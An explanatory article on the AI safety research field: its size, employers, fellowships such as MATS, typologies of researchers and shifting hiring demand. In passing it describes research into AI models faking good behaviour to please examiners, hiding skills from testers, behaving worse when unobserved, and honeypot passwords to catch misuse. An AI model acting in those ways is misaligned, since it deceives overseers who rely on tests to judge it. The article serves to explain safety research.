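# AI safety researchers: the types, the hiring shortages, and whether their work speeds up AI

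## The AI safety field and the people who work in it

AI safety is a small, young field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues a goal its makers never intended or because a person uses it destructively. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Some write policy, lobby governments or run organisations. The rest do technical research, much of it on large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

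### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. For example, a researcher might plant fake passwords among the files an AI system works with, so that any attempt to use them sets off an alarm, a method included in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, such as getting the same answers out of a language model with half the computing power. Far more people and money go into capabilities research than into safety research.

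Three branches of safety research come up constantly: alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Safety researchers define alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, so an aligned system might still be too weak to succeed, or might help a scammer. Definitions differ on whose wishes count. 80,000 Hours collects six of them, some about a single operator and some about humanity. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network, the web of learned numbers that makes up a modern AI model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations the network performs. Evaluation tests a model with artificial prompts and scenarios to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold.

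Safety and capabilities research differ in purpose, but work done for one can serve the other. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Researchers can use this to make a model refuse dangerous requests. But a model that responds better to what people want is also a better product, and developers now use RLHF on most of the leading models. This kind of side effect is called a capabilities externality, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges the worry in a note. It says market incentives might have produced such techniques anyway, in which case the extra effort of safety researchers brings the safety benefit a bit sooner, but also brings more capable AI sooner. 80,000 Hours adds that the worry does not apply to all safety work, which seems right, since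 work with fake passwords, for example, does very little to make a model more capable.

### Who employs safety researchers

The best-known employers are the frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. Safety researchers there can work on models before release, and they work alongside a much larger staff whose job is to improve the models.

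How separate the two groups are varies and keeps changing. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives a reasonable case for mixing the groups, along with the case against. Researchers who work alongside the builders can catch problems early, while a safety team that arrives at the end of development finds them after the important decisions have been made. But a separate team can push back when the safest choice conflicts with a product launch. Mixing the groups also makes safety researchers harder to count, because it removes the most convenient boundary between them and other researchers.

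Most employers outside the labs are tiny. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do or once did technical safety work and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one. Fifty-five of the 70 have ten people or fewer. The larger nonprofits include METR, with 31, and Apollo Research, with 19, which both specialise in evaluations and date from 2023. Some employers are start-ups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, with 29.

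The largest entry in McAleese's technical table is a government body, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and has 50 people. Universities account for roughly 130 people in about fifteen active professors' research groups and centres, including ones at Cambridge, MIT and Peking University. That is more than the 90 or so people McAleese counted at frontier labs and Meta combined, though there is good reason to think the lab figures are too low.

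The last group is independent researchers, who belong to no organisation and live on grants. Much of their money, and much of the nonprofits' money, comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of what people in the field had published about hiring, Zurek (2026) estimated that the foundation probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Zurek also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work on awarding such grants. A researcher whose project does not appeal to these few dozen people may therefore have to find an employer or stop.

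### Courses, fellowships and jobs

People from outside the field usually get into technical safety work by taking a course, then doing a fellowship, then getting a job. Those with a doctorate in machine learning, or a friend at a lab, can often skip the course and the fellowship.

Courses are the broadest route into the field. BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that teaches AI safety and helps its students find careers, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. Some courses are more like boot camps, such as ARENA in London, which teaches alignment engineering in person for four to five weeks to engineers who can already program in Python. ARENA covers their travel, housing and meals.

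A fellowship is a funded programme, lasting weeks or months, in which newcomers do safety work under a mentor. Research fellows normally finish with a paper or project that a future employer can read. The largest and best-known fellowship is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), its fellows spend 12 weeks on full-time research with a mentor from a major lab, receive a stipend of $1,250 and computing power worth $2,000 each week, and can sometimes stay for another six to twelve months. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 and puts its fellows into small teams that take a project from first idea to publication in 13 weeks. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts ten weeks. Astra, in Berkeley, lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and requires no previous experience in AI safety.

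A fellowship is something between a degree and a trial period. Fellows get supervision, a small salary and a finished piece of work, while organisations get to assess someone they might hire. Fellowships have become the usual way for researchers to enter the field. There are many programmes, but they are highly selective. According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety. Zurek warns against assuming the same of other programmes, since MATS is prestigious and probably places its alumni better than most.

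### How many people there are

Nobody has a reliable headcount of the field, partly because the biggest employers will not disclose theirs. In March 2026 Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, asked the frontier labs how many safety staff they had, and they declined to answer. Olson instead published an estimate from Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026).

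Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to the column as Mint published it. Of these, 119 worked at Anthropic. The firm's broad definition of safety work covered making AI systems follow human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from driving users into psychosis. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

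OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, and all again declined to supply a better one. Anthropic gave the most specific reply. It argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people there whose day job is reducing AI risk. xAI did not respond.

The objection is plausible. A search of this kind could easily miss a researcher who works on safety every day but whose public profile mentions only "research", and Olson accepted that it probably missed people. But the broad definition also inflates the count by including bug hunters and temporary fellows whom few would call safety researchers. The labs could resolve the question by publishing their own figures. Until they do, 373 is a rough figure, more likely too low than too high.

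The 3.4% is the share of safety researchers among all 11,000 employees, including people in sales and product work. The number of safety researchers must be larger relative to the number of capabilities researchers alone. The figure will also date quickly. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new staff going into product development, engineering, research and sales. Unless safety hiring grew at the same pace, the safety share at OpenAI has fallen since.

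McAleese's September 2025 count is still the most detailed for the field as a whole. McAleese searched for safety organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, then visited their websites and estimated each organisation's staff by hand. The count came to about 620 people in technical work and 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or roughly 1,100 in total.

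Readers of the analysis found both overcounting and undercounting. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. An academic who works on technical safety made the more serious criticism that the method counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while a lot of safety work happens elsewhere, especially in universities. McAleese agreed. The table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

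Two comparisons suggest that 1,100 is too low. First, McAleese counted 85 technical safety staff at three companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, Glass.ai counted 373 at those three and xAI. Using Glass.ai's figure instead would raise the technical total from 620 to around 900, a large but rough correction because the definitions don't match. Second, if nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students really hold full-time safety jobs, almost everyone in a field of 1,100 would have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field is bigger than that or BlueDot defines safety jobs generously, and probably both are true.

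80,000 Hours also considers 1,100 a likely undercount and estimates, without showing a calculation, that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, told a reader he was "pretty confident" that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which had not yet been published.

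An outdated estimate of the field's size still circulates. In January 2023, Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* estimated that around 400 people did such work, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Roughly 800 more people worked in complementary roles, though that number was highly uncertain. Hilton reached the figure of 400 by combining three estimates, whose averages for technical researchers alone ranged from 196 to 580. In spring 2026, Zurek still called this the latest high-quality estimate available, but mistakenly credited it to Todd.

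McAleese's figure of 1,100 is nearly triple the figure of 400 from less than three years earlier. Part of the increase is real growth and part comes from a different way of counting, but nobody can say how much is due to each. A sensible working figure for late 2026 is about a thousand technical safety researchers, perhaps somewhat more, in a wider field of a few thousand people. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI industry is growing even faster than the safety field, in both money and staff.

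The AI safety field is so small that a few hundred more people would make a visible difference, and thousands apply to its fellowships. What kinds of people does it lack, and would their work also speed up AI?

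## Types of AI safety researcher

One popular scheme sorts AI safety researchers into connectors, iterators and amplifiers. It comes from staff at MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, who interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. In May 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues published the scheme in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which also acknowledges four earlier schemes that classify quite different things.

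### Earlier schemes

The oldest scheme sorts people by how much say they have over the research. Shah's career advice page, *FAQ* (2021), distinguished research leads, who generate agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) adapted this scheme, renaming the helpers "contributors" and dividing both roles into theoretical and empirical versions.

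An empirical lead might propose testing whether a model can hide a skill from its testers. The lead needs moderate programming skill, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, and strong research taste, which Rogers-Smith defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. The contributor who builds the test needs strong programming skill but only moderate research taste. Theoretical leads work mostly by thinking and writing, and they need exceptionally good judgement because they can rarely check their ideas against reality. Theoretical contributors barely existed in May 2022, when Rogers-Smith knew of such jobs only at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The guide also lists professors and software engineers.

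In practice, seniority and credentials distinguished leads from contributors. Most leads had doctorates, and DeepMind required one for research scientists but not for research engineers. Still, Rogers-Smith could name ten people without doctorates who did a lead's work and clearly deserved funding.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, sorted people by their role in a team of three. *MATS Models* (2022) describes the teams Wentworth ran at MATS that summer, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a cross between a distiller and a facilitator. Wentworth reasoned that possible theories vastly outnumber true ones, so finding a true one takes a lot of information. Experiments supply that information, but nobody could run enough of them blindly, so a theorist has to work out which ones would rule out many theories at once. The distillitator draws out the theorist's half-formed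 ideas by asking for examples and repeating the ideas back, without adding anything, and later writes up the team's work.

Wentworth split the work this way because people with even two of the three skills are hard to find. Wentworth still encouraged everyone to do some of everything. The experimentalist only had to make sure the code got written if nobody else was writing it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, sorted people by their beliefs about the problem. "Prosers" expect AI to improve gradually and think researchers can learn to align powerful systems by experimenting on weaker ones. "Poets" expect sudden jumps and put more trust in theory, since the systems worth experimenting on may arrive too late to learn from. Kosoy meant these as two ends of a spectrum and thought almost nobody was at either end. She considered Eliezer Yudkowsky a typical poet because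 of his warnings about AI, but he rejected the label, since he did not expect solutions on paper to work either.

The fourth scheme, from *Mosaic and Palimpsests* (Shimi, 2022), sorts bodies of work rather than people. A mosaic is a set of works that fit a structure the researcher had in mind from the start. Shimi's main example is Yudkowsky's long series of essays known as the Sequences. A palimpsest, named after the manuscripts that medieval monks scraped and wrote over, is a set of works in which later ones keep revising earlier ones, because the researcher began with an intuition and no clear plan. Shimi's example is the blog posts of Paul Christiano, who returns to the same few topics and corrects the previous version each time.

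Shimi took the idea from the economist David Galenson, who had divided artists into those who plan a work completely, like Picasso, and those who find it by trial and error, like Cézanne. Galenson classified the artists themselves, but Shimi thought people were too quirky for that. Shimi's essay, written at Conjecture, an AI safety company, first listed the work of a researcher called Steve under mosaics. Steve studies how an AI modelled on the brain might behave. He replied that he had been rewriting the same ideas over and over for years, and Shimi agreed and moved him to the other list.

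### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The MATS scheme sorts people by what they are best at.

A connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory about AI to experiments on it. Suppose someone argues that a model trained to please its examiners might learn to fake good behaviour. A connector works out what should be true of today's models if the argument is right, designs an experiment that could prove it wrong, and uses the result to improve the theory. Most connectors can run experiments themselves. According to yams and colleagues, they choose experiments based on a worked-out picture of the problem, where other researchers might go by instinct or by what everyone else is doing. Their examples of connectors are Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research; Evan Hubinger of Anthropic; and Alex Turner, who proved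 early theorems about when AI agents would seek power.

An iterator is a strong empiricist who moves quickly between experiments and learns from each one. The main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who has contributed to many different projects by setting priorities well and using the idle time between tasks. The other examples are Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both known for mechanistic interpretability, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

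Iterators are the only type that yams and colleagues subdivide by experience. A new iterator may work on a problem just because someone said it was useful. An experienced one predicts an experiment's results in detail, changes course when those predictions are wrong, and already knows what to run next when computers become free. Some iterators develop good research taste this way, without starting from a grand theory.

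An amplifier knows enough to do useful research but is better at managing, communicating and organising. For example, an amplifier might notice that three colleagues are each building the same tool, get them to build one together, and write the grant application that pays for a fourth colleague. Amplifiers rarely come up with the research ideas. Yams and colleagues write that most fieldbuilding organisations, including MATS, consist of amplifiers.

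According to yams and colleagues, an amplifier's impact is multiplicative, and one of them estimated it in a reply to a reader. In that estimate, a manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces, which makes the manager worth roughly 2.5 to 5 employees. This holds only if the organisation can find those iterators and could not have hired them without the manager. The "half" is also a guess, so the calculation is more useful for explaining the idea than for measuring a manager's impact.

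### How each type is spotted and trained

According to yams and colleagues, most people take years to develop the skills to contribute to AI safety, and the research phase of MATS lasted only ten weeks at the time. MATS therefore preferred applicants who were already 90% of the way there, and much of its work was recognising them.

Iterators are the easiest to recognise because nearly all of them have already proved themselves in another field, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. Yams and colleagues offer two rules of thumb for comparing them. If two postdocs have had equally long careers, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of the same quality is the better iterator. If two people have the same score on CodeSignal, a programming test, the one who finished sooner is the better iterator.

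These rules are cruder than the definition. The number of papers someone has published depends a lot on their supervisor and co-authors, and it is hard to hold quality equal when comparing paper counts. A fast programmer who picks dull experiments would satisfy both rules. The rules probably identify people who work quickly, but speed is only part of what makes Perez or Nanda good.

An iterator hired from outside the field may need six months or more to learn the subject. After that, iterators improve by running many experiments and talking to other researchers about what to try next. Some improve faster than others, and some never lead a team.

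Connectors are much harder to spot. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence or a programming test would do. Most of those who had a view preferred long conversations with several experts, usually spread over weeks. One suggested that MATS should interview every applicant who passed an initial screen, saying this would cost less and be more accurate than relying on tests and written questions. Wentworth had found the same order of difficulty two years earlier: a CV full of machine-learning work identifies an experimentalist, a good writing sample identifies a distillitator, and theorists are the hardest to recognise, especially since most of them explain their ideas badly. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since Wentworth was also working with MATS participants.

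Yams and colleagues say that training a connector takes a lot of time and money, but nobody has estimated how many months it takes. Connectors need to read widely and argue regularly with a circle of knowledgeable people, who are busy and many of whom work in places that outsiders can't easily enter. MATS concluded that it should treat connectors more like artists on a residency than students at a boot camp, and should not judge them by what they produced in a few weeks.

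Amplifiers mostly learn their skills by managing people and projects in jobs outside AI safety. Their backgrounds vary so much that yams and colleagues struggled to say what to look for, apart from management experience. Organisations often hire amplifiers who know little about AI safety and let them learn about it afterwards, perhaps through a reading course or, if they are ambitious, ARENA. But amplifiers have to understand a rather particular research culture, and yams and colleagues suspect that people who fit into it easily tend to be weaker at management and communication.

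### Why new iterators are useful sooner than new connectors

A new iterator can rely on someone else's judgement about which experiments to run. Safety teams at frontier labs have long lists of experiments to try, and a newcomer who can program can take one from the list. If the experiment was a poor idea, the team loses a few days and learns something from the failure. Each result also shows the manager how the newcomer is progressing. After a year, the newcomer has made many small contributions and developed some judgement about which experiments are worth running.

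A connector's contribution is choosing the question, so a new connector can't rely on anyone else's judgement about what to work on. Their first choices are likely to be poor. According to Wentworth, almost all possible theories are wrong or useless, and a newcomer has seen few of the facts that would rule them out. Experiments often can't help yet either, because many connectors theorise about AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Yams and colleagues add that connectors are more likely than iterators to get stuck on their first idea, which is why they need people to argue with. A connector who gets stuck and can't explain the idea to others may be rejected repeatedly, and so lose access to the people who could have improved it.

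When asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good", because plenty of such people had ideas that were not very good.

For these reasons, new connectors contribute little on average. Training them may still be worthwhile, because a connector who succeeds can redirect the whole field. But a funder who backs ten of them should expect very few results for a long time, and meanwhile will have trouble telling which of the ten was worth backing.

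### One researcher under five schemes

The schemes are easier to compare when applied to the same person. Ruth, an invented researcher, used to develop software and now works at a small nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Her manager asks whether language models behave worse when the context suggests nobody is watching. Ruth writes a test, runs it, finds the result odd, changes one thing and runs it again. After two months and forty versions, she has dropped the original question for a better one, about how models recognise a test. She expects AI to improve steadily, and she thinks experiments on current models are the best preparation for later ones.

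| Scheme | What it sorts | Ruth's label | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers-Smith and Shah | Who chooses the project | Empirical research contributor | Ruth starts proposing and leading projects |
| Wentworth | Jobs within a team of three | Experimentalist | Ruth joins a team that already has one and needs a writer |
| Kosoy | Beliefs about AI progress and the value of experiments | Proser | Ruth comes to expect a sudden jump and to trust theory more |
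| Shimi | The shape of a body of work | Her results form a palimpsest | Ruth plans a series of papers and sticks to the plan |
| yams and colleagues | What a person is best at | Iterator | Ruth turns out to be better at managing than at research |

Ruth's five labels go together naturally, and many researchers probably share them all, but any one could change without the others. A promotion would move Ruth from contributor to lead without changing how she thinks, so "iterator" does not mean "junior". Nanda and Olah are iterators in the MATS scheme, and both have set the direction of other people's research.

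Christiano's case shows that the label "iterator" can be misleading. He is a connector to yams and colleagues, a proser to Kosoy and a research lead to Rogers-Smith, and he wrote Shimi's clearest example of a palimpsest. He works by constant revision, so connectors iterate too, but on ideas. An employer who took the label literally might send a young researcher like him to the wrong team.

### Where research engineers fit

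The most useful objection to the MATS scheme came from a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, who commented on the report when it came out. The commenter said that the team most wanted managers at the time, but thought that the report had understated the importance of research engineers, who build the software that large experiments run on. One example was the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which picked out millions of concepts inside one of Anthropic's Claude models. The commenter said the work would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without engineers who solved very hard technical problems.

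Someone who spends four months getting an enormous dataset to move between machines without crashing does not clearly fit any one type. They have made other people's research possible, as an amplifier does, but by writing code. They have not connected theory to experiment, and they may not have designed any experiments.

In reply, yams and colleagues called research engineer "a pretty Iterator-specced role" with different technical requirements. They said an iterator who has had to build their own tools would be well prepared for the job, and that programming tests would help find candidates.

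This is reasonable advice for a fellowship, because it implies that MATS could train both kinds of people in much the same way. It is a weaker defence of the scheme, because iterators are defined by choosing the next experiment well, which an excellent engineer may never have to do. Yams and colleagues also treat the two as different in their summary of hiring, where they say small organisations want iterators more than they want machine-learning engineers. That comparison would make no sense if the engineers were iterators.

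Rogers-Smith's older guide handles this case better because it lists software engineer as a separate role. One example it gives of the work is building frameworks for neural networks too large to fit on a single chip. The guide also cites Anthropic's view that long coding experience is harder to acquire than machine learning skills, which the company can teach.

MATS has since moved in this direction. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a follow-up report, which separates two kinds of technical job at frontier labs. Researchers test new safety ideas, and implementers build the successful ones into the company's products. An implementer might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or at following instructions. Implementers fit the three types as badly as the research engineers in the Anthropic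 comment do, though those engineers build software for experiments. The implementer's job requires senior engineering skill, and labs usually fill it from their own staff.

### Whether the types predict good work

Yams and colleagues caution that researchers' abilities tend to converge with experience, so senior people often don't fit neatly into one type. They also note that few people belong purely to one type, and that their named examples leave out many influential researchers whose careers did not obviously fit.

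The named examples help explain what the types mean, but they can't show that most researchers fall into three groups. All the examples are senior researchers, whom the types describe worst, and all were chosen because they fitted.

Sources differ even on how to classify the researchers they use as examples. Rogers-Smith's guide groups Christiano and Olah together as people who became leads capable of setting good, novel agendas. Yams and colleagues then put Christiano among the connectors and Olah among the iterators. In the follow-up, MATS describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, and iterators as people who work quickly on established agendas. Olah did as much as anyone to establish mechanistic interpretability, which would make him a connector by the newer description. In eighteen months, the distinction shifted from how a researcher chooses experiments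 to how new the resulting agenda is.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the types predict anything, though a test would not be very hard to run. Two people could independently classify each new MATS fellow. If they often disagreed, the types would be too vague to use. If they usually agreed, MATS could check a few years later whether the types had predicted who did well in which job, and whether they made predictions more accurate than a programming score and a mentor's opinion alone.

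The existing evidence for these types comes from interviews, and MATS calls the follow-up a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman answered that MATS had not expressly assessed this, though the three roles still seemed "pretty solid as archetypes". He added that labs now wanted something closer to a mixture of connector and iterator. Interviews with employers are good evidence that employers find these terms natural, but they reveal little about who will do good research, since an employer only sees the people it hired.

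Of the five schemes, only Shimi's builds on earlier work that measured anything, and that work studied artists. Galenson counted preparatory drawings and outlines to see who planned, then used auction prices and textbook mentions to see at what age each artist did their best work. Shimi had to drop the first measure because readers of a research result can't see how much planning went into it.

For now, the types are a vocabulary for hiring, but they also affect admissions to MATS. After the 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favour iterators, partly because they often grow into connectors' jobs anyway, and to avoid selection methods that would screen out amplifiers. An aspiring researcher whom MATS takes for an inexperienced connector may therefore have a harder time getting in than an equally able iterator, although nobody has validated the distinction. MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, still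 uses the terms in public. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a podcast interview with Kidd, describes connectors as people who define new agendas and often found organisations. On another podcast, Into AI Safety, Kidd called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of fieldbuilding.

People assessing an individual researcher tend to score separate abilities rather than assign a type. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* opens with a roughly weighted list of criteria that its author's strong collaborators usually meet. Employers told MATS that they would like mentors to rate fellows on research taste, speed, communication and independence. Ratings like these can describe a fast researcher with poor taste, or a theorist who manages people well, without forcing either into a category. Google DeepMind's safety team, which Shah now leads, says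 in a recent hiring notice that it has no one "type" in mind. It thinks of everyone it hires as a "member of technical staff", with some leaning more towards engineering and others more towards science.

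## Which types organisations want, and how AI is changing the answer

In 2024 most AI safety employers wanted iterators, and hardly any were looking for connectors. By late 2025 they still wanted iterators but expected AI to take over much of an iterator's work within a few years. Both findings come from interviews by MATS staff.

### How MATS ran the interviews

In 2024, Yams and colleagues held 31 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, to check a claim they kept hearing, that the field mainly lacks research leaders. They promised everyone anonymity and published what they called a distilled consensus, so its views can't be attributed to any named person or organisation. They found the claim partly true, mostly of mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than big ideas.

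Teichman conducted 23 interviews for the follow-up by MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025, covering labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings about policy jobs are based on fewer interviews.

Neither study reports how many interviewees gave each answer, so when the follow-up reports that a majority of technical organisations expected something, that could mean eight out of fifteen or fourteen out of fifteen. MATS also trains people many of these employers might hire, so some interviewees may have answered with a fellowship's likely graduates in mind.

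### What employers wanted in 2024

Safety teams at frontier labs wanted iterators most, then amplifiers. They had a long backlog of experiments, as well as many questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. The ideal recruit was an experienced iterator who could take one of those questions, run a series of experiments on it and act on each result without stopping to write it up. Almost every job at a lab also required excellent software skills, because such a large codebase can overwhelm a weaker developer.

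Small organisations, with fewer than ten staff, also put iterators first. Most existed because one connector had an idea and wanted a team to pursue it, so a second connector would mainly have brought other ideas. These organisations were also short of money, and the founders could usually manage the team themselves.

That stopped working at around 20 staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers most and iterators second, since a founder who can keep track of six people's projects will struggle with twenty. Several had hoped to find a manager with a strong research vision, but noticed that people with one tended to be worse at compromise. The existing leaders could supply the vision, so these employers looked for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety.

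Academics wanted iterators too, but they valued connectors more than labs or small organisations did. Universities study many approaches to AI besides language models, and academics prize work that relates language models to older ideas in the field.

Independent researchers have no employer, so yams and colleagues asked funders about them. The funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in the few directions they already considered promising, and fewer speculative new agendas. Yams and colleagues inferred that independent researchers should work more like iterators than connectors. The inference is reasonable, though the funders were talking about proposals, not types of people.

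One of the study's authors later reported that many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." About four in five of those hires would be iterators. This is compatible with growing organisations putting amplifiers first, because an organisation that wants many more iterators in the long run may still need a manager as its next hire.

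The people applying to MATS and similar programmes did not match this demand. Many were aspiring connectors, and yams and colleagues concluded that the field was probably attracting too many inexperienced connectors.

### Objections to the 2024 ranking

Existing organisations are poor judges of how many founders a field needs. One reader compared asking them how many connectors they wanted to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The company will say about one, however many new companies the economy could support. Yams and colleagues largely conceded the objection when they replied that they had deliberately said little about founding organisations, since that depends on strategy for the whole field. If small organisations form around connectors' ideas, a field that trained people only for existing vacancies would eventually stop producing new organisations.

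Tsvi, a commenter who favours theoretical work, took the argument further under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong. Tsvi argued that the study confused the help people in the field say they could use with the work needed to align a very powerful AI. Tsvi's impression was that nearly all of those people would have agreed that their own plans for alignment wouldn't work. If so, a newcomer with a fresh approach might be worth more than another person working on existing plans. Tsvi also suspected that low demand perpetuates itself, because funders rarely back clever young people who have no plan, so few of them apply, and funders then see few worth backing.

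Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the study described which jobs and grants existed, not which ones should exist, and used "talent needs" to mean openings. He added that misleading newcomers about the market for theoretical work would help nobody, and that people who disliked the market could found organisations or petition funders. Tsvi accepted his point about the phrase "talent needs". The ranking is therefore a good guide to getting hired, but a much weaker one to what the field lacks.

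Another reader worried that more iterators would bring diminishing returns, because if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably found the easiest results. One of the authors replied that interviewees were pursuing many different agendas, each of which could probably absorb more than 100 iterators with enough managers and money. The author would even have raised the reader's figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude. This is better read as enthusiasm than as an estimate, since it would mean at least 10,000 people, several times the size of the whole field.

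The same author agreed that each additional person of the same type adds less, and guessed that five iterators, an amplifier and a connector would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 iterators. Nobody has tested that guess. The author meant the advice to favour iterators to hold for "at least a few months", until somebody checked again.

Anthropic's interpretability team was an exception to the ranking for labs, because it most wanted managers. The team wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a shortage of management was likely to limit its growth. According to Anthropic's job advert *Team Manager, Interpretability*, leading a larger team takes four kinds of expertise, which is too much for one person to sustain. The company therefore pairs a technical lead with a manager, who by default looks after people and projects.

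Yams and colleagues replied that one team's needs did not contradict a summary of many teams. They predicted that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would ask less of its managers, as DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. The reply is fair, but the example suggests that the ranking should sort employers by how fast they are growing instead. A fast-growing team inside a lab has much the same problem as a fast-growing nonprofit and wants the same kind of person.

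### What changed by late 2025

Technical employers still strongly preferred iterators when Teichman interviewed them. Demand for amplifiers was growing, especially in governance, where organisations needed people who could turn technical findings into policy. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Over two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks.

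The 2024 answers help explain this forecast. A founder then needed several iterators to pursue one set of ideas, so a second connector would have added ideas without adding anyone to test them. If AI agents can run the experiments, an organisation may run short of good ideas rather than people to test them. Replying to a reader, Teichman said more bluntly that the labs admit AI will largely replace iterators' skills in a few years, and that they want, at a minimum, iterators with "extreme research taste".

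Some lab teams told MATS Research that AI had "completely changed" their processes in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build entire software features on their own. Senior engineers were getting far more out of these agents than juniors were. Suppose an agent writes the code for a set of experiments and copies the same data-loading routine into nine files. The code runs, but the first change to the data format will break all nine files. A senior engineer sees this and tells the agent to write the routine once, whereas a junior engineer accepts the code because it works, and the team has to rewrite all of it a few months later.

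The agent saves both engineers typing, but only the senior engineer can judge the result. Teichman concluded that automation may raise the standard people must meet to contribute, because it makes engineering judgement more valuable and routine coding less valuable. This conclusion is an impression from interviews, not a measurement, and it concerns the agents of 2025. An agent that could review another agent's design well would remove much of the senior engineer's advantage.

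Employers have since started to ask for taste explicitly. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a safety job paying between $295,000 and $445,000, and said it was "especially important" that applicants be "tasteful and strategic", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a conference of machine-learning researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that he expects AI to amplify people more than replace them. He recommends building skills that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgement.

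### Testing AI's research taste

All this advice assumes that AI will learn to run experiments long before it learns to choose them. That assumption seemed safe in December 2025, when Parv Mahajan and colleagues published *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models. They were "quite confident" that the leading models did not have superhuman taste. Ten months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts, and the best model did better than the experts.

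Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* does not test picking problems, because it supplies them. Its eight tasks come from areas of AI development such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had decided not to use.

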